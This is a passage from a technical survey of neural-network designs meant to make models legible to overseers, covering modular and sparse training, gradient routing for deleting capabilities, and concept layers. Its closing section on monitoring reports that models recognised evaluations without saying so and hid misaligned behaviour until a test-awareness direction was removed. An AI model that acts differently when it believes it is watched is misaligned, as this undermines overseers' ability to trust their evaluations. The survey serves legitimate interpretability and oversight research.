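The second experiment tested whether networks reuse a module. The network had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. It could have used the same weights for both, but the masks for the two sums hardly overlapped. After the team removed every weight in the mask for the first sum, the feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and the recurrent network almost always got it right. This is stronger evidence of separation than a small circuit found by pruning, because nobody had selected the remaining weights for their ability to do the second sum.

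The network had functional modules, but two of them did the same thing, so someone who worked out how the first adder operates would have to study the second one separately. Having spare weights probably contributes to this duplication. When the team taught a network a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, it used mostly new weights for each task and shared weights between tasks only once it had no free ones left.

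Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks duplicate functions because sending data to a shared module is hard. An ordinary layer uses the same weights to move data and to transform it, which makes it hard to deliver two inputs to the same place in the same form. If they are right, an explicit routing mechanism might reduce duplication, though they did not test one.

### How few connections force a division of labour?

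In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built networks with a known structure and measured how the modules divided the work. Each network had two modules of 100 neurons, and each module saw one handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

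The researchers varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

$$Q=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which runs from 0, when every possible connection exists, to 0.5, when there are none between the modules. They measured specialisation by comparing how closely a module is linked to its own digit, $M_{\text{own}}$, and to the other module's digit, $M_{\text{other}}$:

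$$\frac{M_{\text{own}}-M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}}+M_{\text{other}}}.$$

For example, the score is 0.5 if a classifier that reads one module identifies that module's digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time. The classifier had to read the module through a layer of only five neurons. Without this bottleneck, it could recognise digits well even from a module with random weights, so a good score would have shown nothing about training.

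Specialisation appeared only when the modules were almost disconnected. On two of the three measures, it began to rise when $p$ fell below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. $Q$ is about 0.49 at that point. At $Q=0.35$, where about 18% of the possible connections exist, a network could have almost no specialisation. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose earlier, but not substantially until $p$ had fallen to about 0.11.

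*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) shows that other limits also affect specialisation. With 25 neurons per module, more connections between modules made the network more accurate but less specialised. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections had the largest effect on specialisation. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered more, and the modules specialised mainly when one was too small to recognise two digits. They also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit could then be used to predict the other.

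This result is compatible with the toy models of superposition, where too few neurons made features share them, because the two results concern different kinds of separation. A shortage of neurons can stop two modules from each learning the whole task while also forcing features to share neurons inside each module. Larger modules might mix fewer features in each neuron but duplicate each other's work. Neither study measured both effects in one network.

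A module's function can also change while the network runs. When Béna and Goodman delayed communication between well-connected modules, each module specialised at first, then lost most of its specialisation as soon as communication began. With noisy images that changed at each step, specialisation kept falling. A label based on a module's early activity could therefore be wrong a few steps later.

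Separable tasks don't reliably produce separate groups of neurons either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to remember two independent things. Their neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training penalised information shared between two chosen groups. With the penalty, the groups first took on different functions and later became structurally separate.

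### Learned modules and ideal ones

Perhaps a network needs ready-made modules and a gate that can choose between them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on data where they knew the ideal division. In the simplest task, each example contains two numbers and a label $c$ for one of several rules, and the answer is

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2.$$

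Each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the ideal network has one module per rule. The researchers compared four designs:

- a single network without modules
- modules with a learned gate that sees the whole input
- modules with a learned gate that sees only the rule
- ideal modules, where the researchers assign one module to each rule in advance.

The experiments covered about 20,000 models, on tasks with two to 32 rules. The ideal modules usually performed best. Learned modules generally beat the single network, but often only by a small margin, and they fell further behind the ideal modules as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the single network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better.

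The learned gates often left some modules almost unused, which the team calls collapse. With $R$ rules and $R$ modules, one measure of collapse is $1-R\,p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the least-used module's share of use. With four modules, the score is 0.6 if the least-used module gets 10% of the use, and 0 if all four are used equally. When a module goes unused, another module has to handle its rule as well as its own.

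The gate that received only the rule collapsed less but still fell well short of the ideal, so the numbers in the other gate's input were not the only problem. These networks could represent the ideal division, which only required matching each rule with a module, but training usually didn't find it. The researchers did not tune the settings for each model, so better settings might have helped. They suggest load balancing as one remedy, but a gate that chose at random would also use all the modules equally, and no module would specialize.

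### Training for clusters

Filan's team also tried two ways to make clusters form. One adds a loss penalty based on eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network's connections. These eigenvalues are low when the network is easy to divide, and training can lower them by adjusting the weights. The table shows results for small digit classifiers, with the n-cuts converted to the share of connection strength that leaves a cluster.

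| Penalty | Most weights removed | Leaves its cluster | After shuffling | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84% | 84% | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 59% | 62% | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 74% | 68% | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 46% | 53% | 89.6% |

Networks trained with the penalty alone were *less* clustered than their shuffled versions, so the improvement over ordinary training must have come from the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. The penalty improved the arrangement only when combined with pruning, and accuracy was then almost four percentage points lower than with pruning alone.

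The other method changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplied weights between different tags by 0.6 and weights within a tag by 4.6. This leaves the average size of a weight unchanged, because $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times4.6=1$. Fully connected networks ended up more clustered with no loss of accuracy, but the method had much less effect on convolutional networks. The result shows that starting weights can influence how training arranges a network, but because the tags are random, there is no reason to expect the clusters to match functions a person would recognise.

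### Charging for long connections

We can swap two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with all their weights, without changing what the network computes. Neurons that work together therefore have no reason to be near each other in a diagram. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, changed this by giving every neuron a position in space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, adds a cost to the loss,

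$$\lambda\sum d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects them. The biases have a similar cost. A long connection has to reduce the prediction error by more than a short one to be worth keeping. Every 200 steps or so, the method also tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, and makes the swap if it shortens the connections. This helps because gradual changes to the weights can get stuck in a layout with long connections.

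The clearest evidence that the resulting modules are understandable comes from formulas that the researchers knew. One network had to compute two outputs that depended on different inputs, and it split into two parts with no visible connections between them. Another had to compute

$$\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}.$$

One of the network's layers had only one active neuron, whose value closely tracked the sum under the square root. A person could have found this intermediate step by looking at the diagram.

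The modules in a network that added numbers modulo 59 are harder to name. The diagram showed three branches, and two of them represented numbers as points on a circle. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the branch. The researchers think the branches vote on the answer, which fits the earlier finding that such networks combine several circles with different spacings. The branches are structurally separate, but they all do a version of the same job, and none can do it alone.

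Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error grew by a much larger factor on some of the formulas. For the one above, it rose about elevenfold, though it was still small.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks that learned 20 simple tasks from animal experiments. They arranged 400 neurons on a grid and grouped them by the tasks they served. With the method, neurons in the same group were closer together than in almost any random arrangement. In ordinary networks, and in networks with a weight penalty that ignored distance, the groups existed but were scattered at random. The scatter is unsurprising because position has no effect in those networks, and the test doesn't show whether the scattered groups were densely connected.

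The distance penalty also grows with the total size of the weights, so some of its benefits may come from sparsity alone. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compared the method with a plain penalty on weight size. The study searched digit classifiers for circuits that detect circles or straight lines, and measured how much each circuit's output differed from the full network's.

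| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Plain penalty on weights | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The plain penalty accounts for most of the improvement, and on straight lines the difference between the two penalties is well within the margin of error. The circuits from modular training left out more of the network, about 98.5% versus 95.5%. But the names "circle" and "straight line" come from pairs of digits such as 8 and 3, which also differ in other ways. Nainani also warns that squeezing a network into fewer neurons could make all of them polysemantic. A diagram would then show where the modules are but not what they mean.

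### Separate channels in a transformer

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) divides a transformer's residual stream in two. Attention blocks write only to a token stream, which starts as the word vectors, and MLPs write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Both kinds of block can read the sum of the two streams.

The design also divides each stream into channels, one per attention head, and limits how information moves between them. With independent channels, each head's values and outputs stay in its own channel. With dense mixing, any entry can affect any other, as usual. Between these is Kronecker mixing, in which channel $k$ receives

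$$y_k=\sum_h W_{kh}\,x_h,$$

where $x_h$ is the whole content of channel $h$ and $W_{kh}$ is a single number. With six heads, a person can read all the mixing in one step from a table of 36 numbers. A dense matrix for the same stream, which has 516 entries, would contain about 266,000.

The team trained models with up to 29 million weights on school materials.

| Attention channels | MLP channels | Loss |
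|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 |

Full separation raises the loss by about 8%, and more than half of the increase comes from separating the MLPs. The increase over a standard transformer is probably larger, because even the dense model in this table has two streams. In a separate comparison with shorter training, going from one stream to two raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67.

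Even the "fully independent" model isn't completely divided, because each head still computes its attention pattern from the whole combined stream. One channel can therefore affect another by changing which positions the other channel's head attends to.

The evidence that the channels are understandable is limited. Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most to the word that a pronoun refers to. In the model with independent attention, one head did this 48% of the time, while in the dense model several heads each did it about 25–30% of the time. This suggests that independent attention produced a more specialized head, but the test covered only one task, and the head still attended most to other words in more than half of cases. Deleting the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36%, and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5%. This shows that the model uses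 both streams, but not that each has a function we could describe.

One variant freezes the token stream, so it always contains the original word vectors and we know what it means without such tests. Attention writes to the context stream instead. What a head copies from a position then depends only on the word there, not on anything earlier layers added. The loss was 2.66, about the same as when attention could update the token stream. A person would still have to work out why the head attends to that word and what the MLPs do with the information.

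### Choosing where each example is learned

The methods so far restrict connections and let training decide which job goes where. Gradient routing instead lets developers choose which part of a network learns from which data. For each example, training does the following:

1. Run the network as usual, with every part active.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error.
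3. Multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the kind of example.
4. Update the weights with the result.

If $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(x).$$

Where the mask $m(x)$ is 0 for a weight, the example $x$ can't change that weight, although the weight may still contribute to the answer. Developers can also block the gradient at chosen activations, which stops it from reaching earlier weights through those activations.

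A network with two weights shows how this uses spare freedom. Suppose the network computes $(u+v)x$ and must learn to output $3x$. Any pair with $u+v=3$ gives zero loss. Ordinary training that starts both weights at zero ends at $u=v=1.5$, which splits the skill between them. If the mask sends all updates to $u$, training ends at $u=3$ and $v=0$. The network computes the same function, but we now know that the skill is in $u$.

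This works less well if developers can't identify all the relevant data. Suppose they recognise a fraction $f$ of the examples and route them to $u$, while the rest update both weights. On average $v$ then learns at $1-f$ times the rate of $u$, so it ends at

$$v=\frac{3(1-f)}{2-f}.$$

If they recognise half the examples, $v$ ends at 1, a third of the total. If they recognise 90%, it ends at about 0.27. The leak is smaller than it would be if $v$ had to learn from the unrecognised examples alone, because $u$ also responds to them and reduces the error left for $v$ to correct. In a real network, the leak would also depend on how much the other data teach the same skill.

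EMO also keeps a document's tokens together, but its router chooses the experts. With gradient routing, developers choose both the data and the part of the network it trains, so they have a label for the module before training begins. They know from the label which data shaped the module's weights, but not how the module works. To check that the skill is in the module and nowhere else, they still have to remove the module and test what the network can do.

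## What can an overseer do with a more legible design?

An overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking how a model behaves, may want to remove a module and test what is left, predict where the model will fail, or find out why it gave a particular answer. In their survey on whether understanding how models work makes them safer, Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. So it matters whether a legible design lets an overseer do something that easier methods don't.

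### Predicting a failure

The clearest case of a circuit predicting a failure is the nested-list circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model. The model has to end a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. It does this in three steps:

1. A detector is active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives all the preceding tokens roughly equal attention, so its output is the average of the detector's values.
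3. A later head compares this average with a threshold and promotes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the detector's value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. With $k$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the average is $k/n$. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets gives 0.2 and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. No fixed threshold works at every length, because the head computes a proportion and the task requires a count.

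The full model did fail on long nested lists, and its errors tracked the shrinking average. The researchers also used the circuit to design a second attack. They put unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before a flat list. This raised the average, and the model closed the flat list with two brackets.

Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. One likely reason is that an ordinary attention head's weights add up to one, which makes averaging easier for it than counting. The shared failure shows that studying a sparse model can suggest useful tests for a dense one. It doesn't prove that the dense models use the same circuit, since they could fail on long lists for some other reason.

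Someone could have found this failure just by trying long lists. But the circuit showed which inputs to try and which way the error would go, and that would matter more for failures that are rare in ordinary text. Pearce and colleagues similarly used a bilinear layer's eigenvectors to build patterns that fooled a digit classifier. In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to study. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also think such behaviour may have no simple description.

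### Removing a capability

With gradient routing, developers can try to remove a capability by deleting the weights they assigned to it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After removing the capability, the researchers retrained the model on virology text to see how much would return. The loss was still 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons, compared with 0.032 on general educational text, which corresponds to perplexity about 20% and 3% higher. The damage extended well beyond the 20 words, so the neurons had absorbed related knowledge that nobody had labelled.

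A later version has a more detailed account of the costs. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training then worked as follows:

1. Articles labelled as biology run through the whole model but update only the reserved weights.
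2. A tenth of the other articles run with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. The remaining articles train all the weights as usual.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero for good.

An obvious alternative is to leave biology out of the training data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general topics, the model with deleted weights had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model. This is probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which the weakly filtered model learned, while the new method sent part of that knowledge to the reserved weights.

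Deletion did some damage on general topics, which about 5–6% more training compute would offset. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the final loss was between those of the two filtered models, so the method kept more of this neighbouring knowledge than strict filtering did, but less than weak filtering did.

The model was also slow to relearn biology, needing 92 million biology tokens to match a model that had never lost the subject. The strictly filtered model needed the same number, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model that had gone through RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. The new model's slightly worse general performance may have slowed its relearning. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training was stopped early to match its general loss, its advantage disappeared late in retraining.

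Labelling errors had less effect than the two-weight example in the previous section might suggest. In that example, if developers miss a fifth of the relevant data, a sixth of the skill ends up outside the module. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, probably because these already handled Spanish. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. However, the 0.7% isn't directly comparable to the sixth in the example, because a model may learn a lot from its first million tokens of a language.

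*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules. A developer could switch on a module for trusted biologists and leave it off for everyone else. The paper reports that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, one such model can approximate several models, each trained without a different category of dangerous data. An abstract of the same work describes the modules as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so this is one way to give experts known functions.

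Anthropic notes that nobody has tested the method on a leading model or in production, and that the researchers measured how well models predict text, not what users could do with them. Some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Even after deletion, a user can put the missing information in a prompt.

Data filtering needs no special architecture, and developers already use it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, this reduced the model's lead over random guessing by a third, while preserving its useful abilities. But filtering depends heavily on the labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what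 it flags is harmless, so using it discards over 8% of the training data. Reserved weights are most useful where labels are unreliable or where some users need the knowledge. An overseer can use either method without understanding how the weights produce the capability.

### Tracing an answer to concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights from the company Guide Labs, has a layer designed to show which concepts contribute to each word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can predict several of them at once. Just before the output, a concept layer splits the residual stream $h$ into three parts:

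$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score of a word $y$ is the product of $h$ with the word's output weights $W_y$, so it splits in the same way:

$$h\cdot W_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\hat u\cdot W_y+\varepsilon\cdot W_y,$$

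where $K_i$ is the direction for named concept $i$ and $k_i$ is its activation, between 0 and 1. Suppose the concept "dogs" has an activation of 0.8 and its direction has a product of 2.5 with the weights for "bark". It then adds exactly 2 to the score of "bark".

The names come from labels that an automated system assigned to more than a trillion tokens of training text, marking which concepts occur in each short passage. Training rewards the model for activating the labeled concepts. The labels don't specify which word in the passage expresses a concept, so the model has to learn that.

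Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of similar open models on standard benchmarks, but those models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. To measure that effect, the team trained much smaller models with and without the layer. They describe the performance loss as a small, fixed offset in how models scale with compute. Models with the layer actually improved slightly faster as compute increased, which the researchers attribute to a handicap at the smallest sizes. The layer made up about 89% of the weights in a model with ten million weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

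### Can information bypass the named concepts?

Information can bypass the named concepts through the remainder $\varepsilon$. Training often switches the remainder off at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. Removing it entirely would force all information through the concepts, but the model was too much worse without it, so the design keeps it.

The unnamed concepts are a larger gap. Training encourages them to reproduce whatever the named concepts leave out, so they could encode almost anything. A penalty discourages overlap with the named concepts, but it detects only linear relationships.

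This affects the main test of the design. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts contribute 87.6% of the output scores, but that figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and an overseer needs the share for named concepts alone. If a word got 1 point from named concepts, 6 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder, the test would give 87.5%, although named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total.

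A named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't mention, which is called leakage. For example, the exact activation of "sports" might also reflect someone's gender. To limit leakage, training replaces the model's activations with the true labels, which contain no such extra information. This happens every time at first but only half the time later on, so the model can still benefit from leakage the other half of the time.

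Two other tests are hard to interpret. A language model rated how well the words promoted by each concept matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. The error in detecting named concepts was only 0.002, but a low error is easy to get when most of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If passages contained ten concepts on average and all concepts were equally common, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have an error of about 0.003.

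An overseer can steer the model by strengthening or weakening a concept, much as other researchers steered a router towards experts for time words. But the concept directions also affect unrelated words. When the team subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, the scores of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. They fixed this by lowering only the scores of words that the concept normally promotes. A late checkpoint from the main training run could not be steered reliably, which the team attributed to a lack of training with steering.

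Even if every contribution came from a named concept, the layers before the concept layer would be as opaque as in any other model. An overseer could see that "dogs" made "bark" more likely, but not how the model decided that the passage was about dogs. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the link from concepts to outputs.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Most models that people want to oversee already exist, and nobody designed them to be legible. Gao and colleagues tried to study an existing dense model by training a weight-sparse partner for it. Before every attention and MLP block, a bridge translates activations between the two models. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and cross over to the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

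An overseer could then find a meaningful unit in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense one. The team tried this with two four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave the model a double-quoted string but set the channel as if the string were single-quoted. After translation, this change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

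The second test used a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

These results come from two hand-picked channels on simple tasks, and they show only that the translated changes affect the dense model's behaviour as expected. The dense model could still compute the answer differently from its sparse partner. Each bridge also works much like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so it may leave out information those features don't capture. Weight-sparse training takes so much compute that building a partner for a whole leading model is infeasible. Gao and colleagues suggest training one only on a narrow kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal.

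### Reading models as they are

An overseer may not need a legible architecture. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The team also thinks the need is urgent, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But it doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

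One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The activation is harder to rebuild if the description leaves out important information. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

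Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so a description could contain plausible but wrong details. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. An overseer who relied on the descriptions alone would not have that check.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an even simpler method, which uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is using. Researchers can also change what a model represents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests had found misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, because the model was good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

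Single neurons in ordinary models may be useful too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped auditors find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

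Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes further, proposing as a working hypothesis that most neurons in ordinary networks are readable. The essay re-examines an early image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this holds up, architecture strongly affects legibility, but designers may get more legible networks from changes they would make anyway to help networks learn.

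Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't optimize a model to support the explanations people later extract from it. For instance, sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. This objection is a good reason to test every explanation by intervening on the model, but it also applies to Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts.

For monitoring, the case for reading ordinary models is currently stronger, because it already works on the models people use. Special training looks better for removing knowledge, because Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a trained model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

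The table includes several designs from earlier sections. It doesn't rank them because researchers measured their drawbacks in different ways. The last row, included for comparison, shows an approach that leaves the model unchanged.

| Design choice | What it makes easier | Largest scale tested | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Tracing a circuit and predicting its failures | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
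| Bridges to a sparse partner | Testing a sparse model's features in a dense one | Four-layer models | Training the sparse partner |
| Wide layers with few active neurons | Describing single neurons | Five-layer models of children's stories | About eight times as many MLP neurons for the same loss |
| Gates on links between tokens | Tracing how information moves between tokens | 7 billion weights | Loss about 2% higher |
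| One gate per attention head | Seeing when a head is idle | 15 billion weights | Attention maps are misleading without the gate values |
| Shared pool of experts for each document | Finding the experts for a subject | 14 billion weights | Slightly lower scores on some tests |
| Reserved weights or modules | Removing a capability | 5 billion weights | Labelled data; about 5–6% more compute in a model with 254 million weights |
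| Concept layer | Tracing a word to named concepts | 8 billion weights | Labels for over a trillion tokens; effect on performance at full size unclear |
| None, with activations translated into text | Noticing what a model represents but doesn't say | Claude Opus 4.6 | Training two more language models; descriptions can be wrong |
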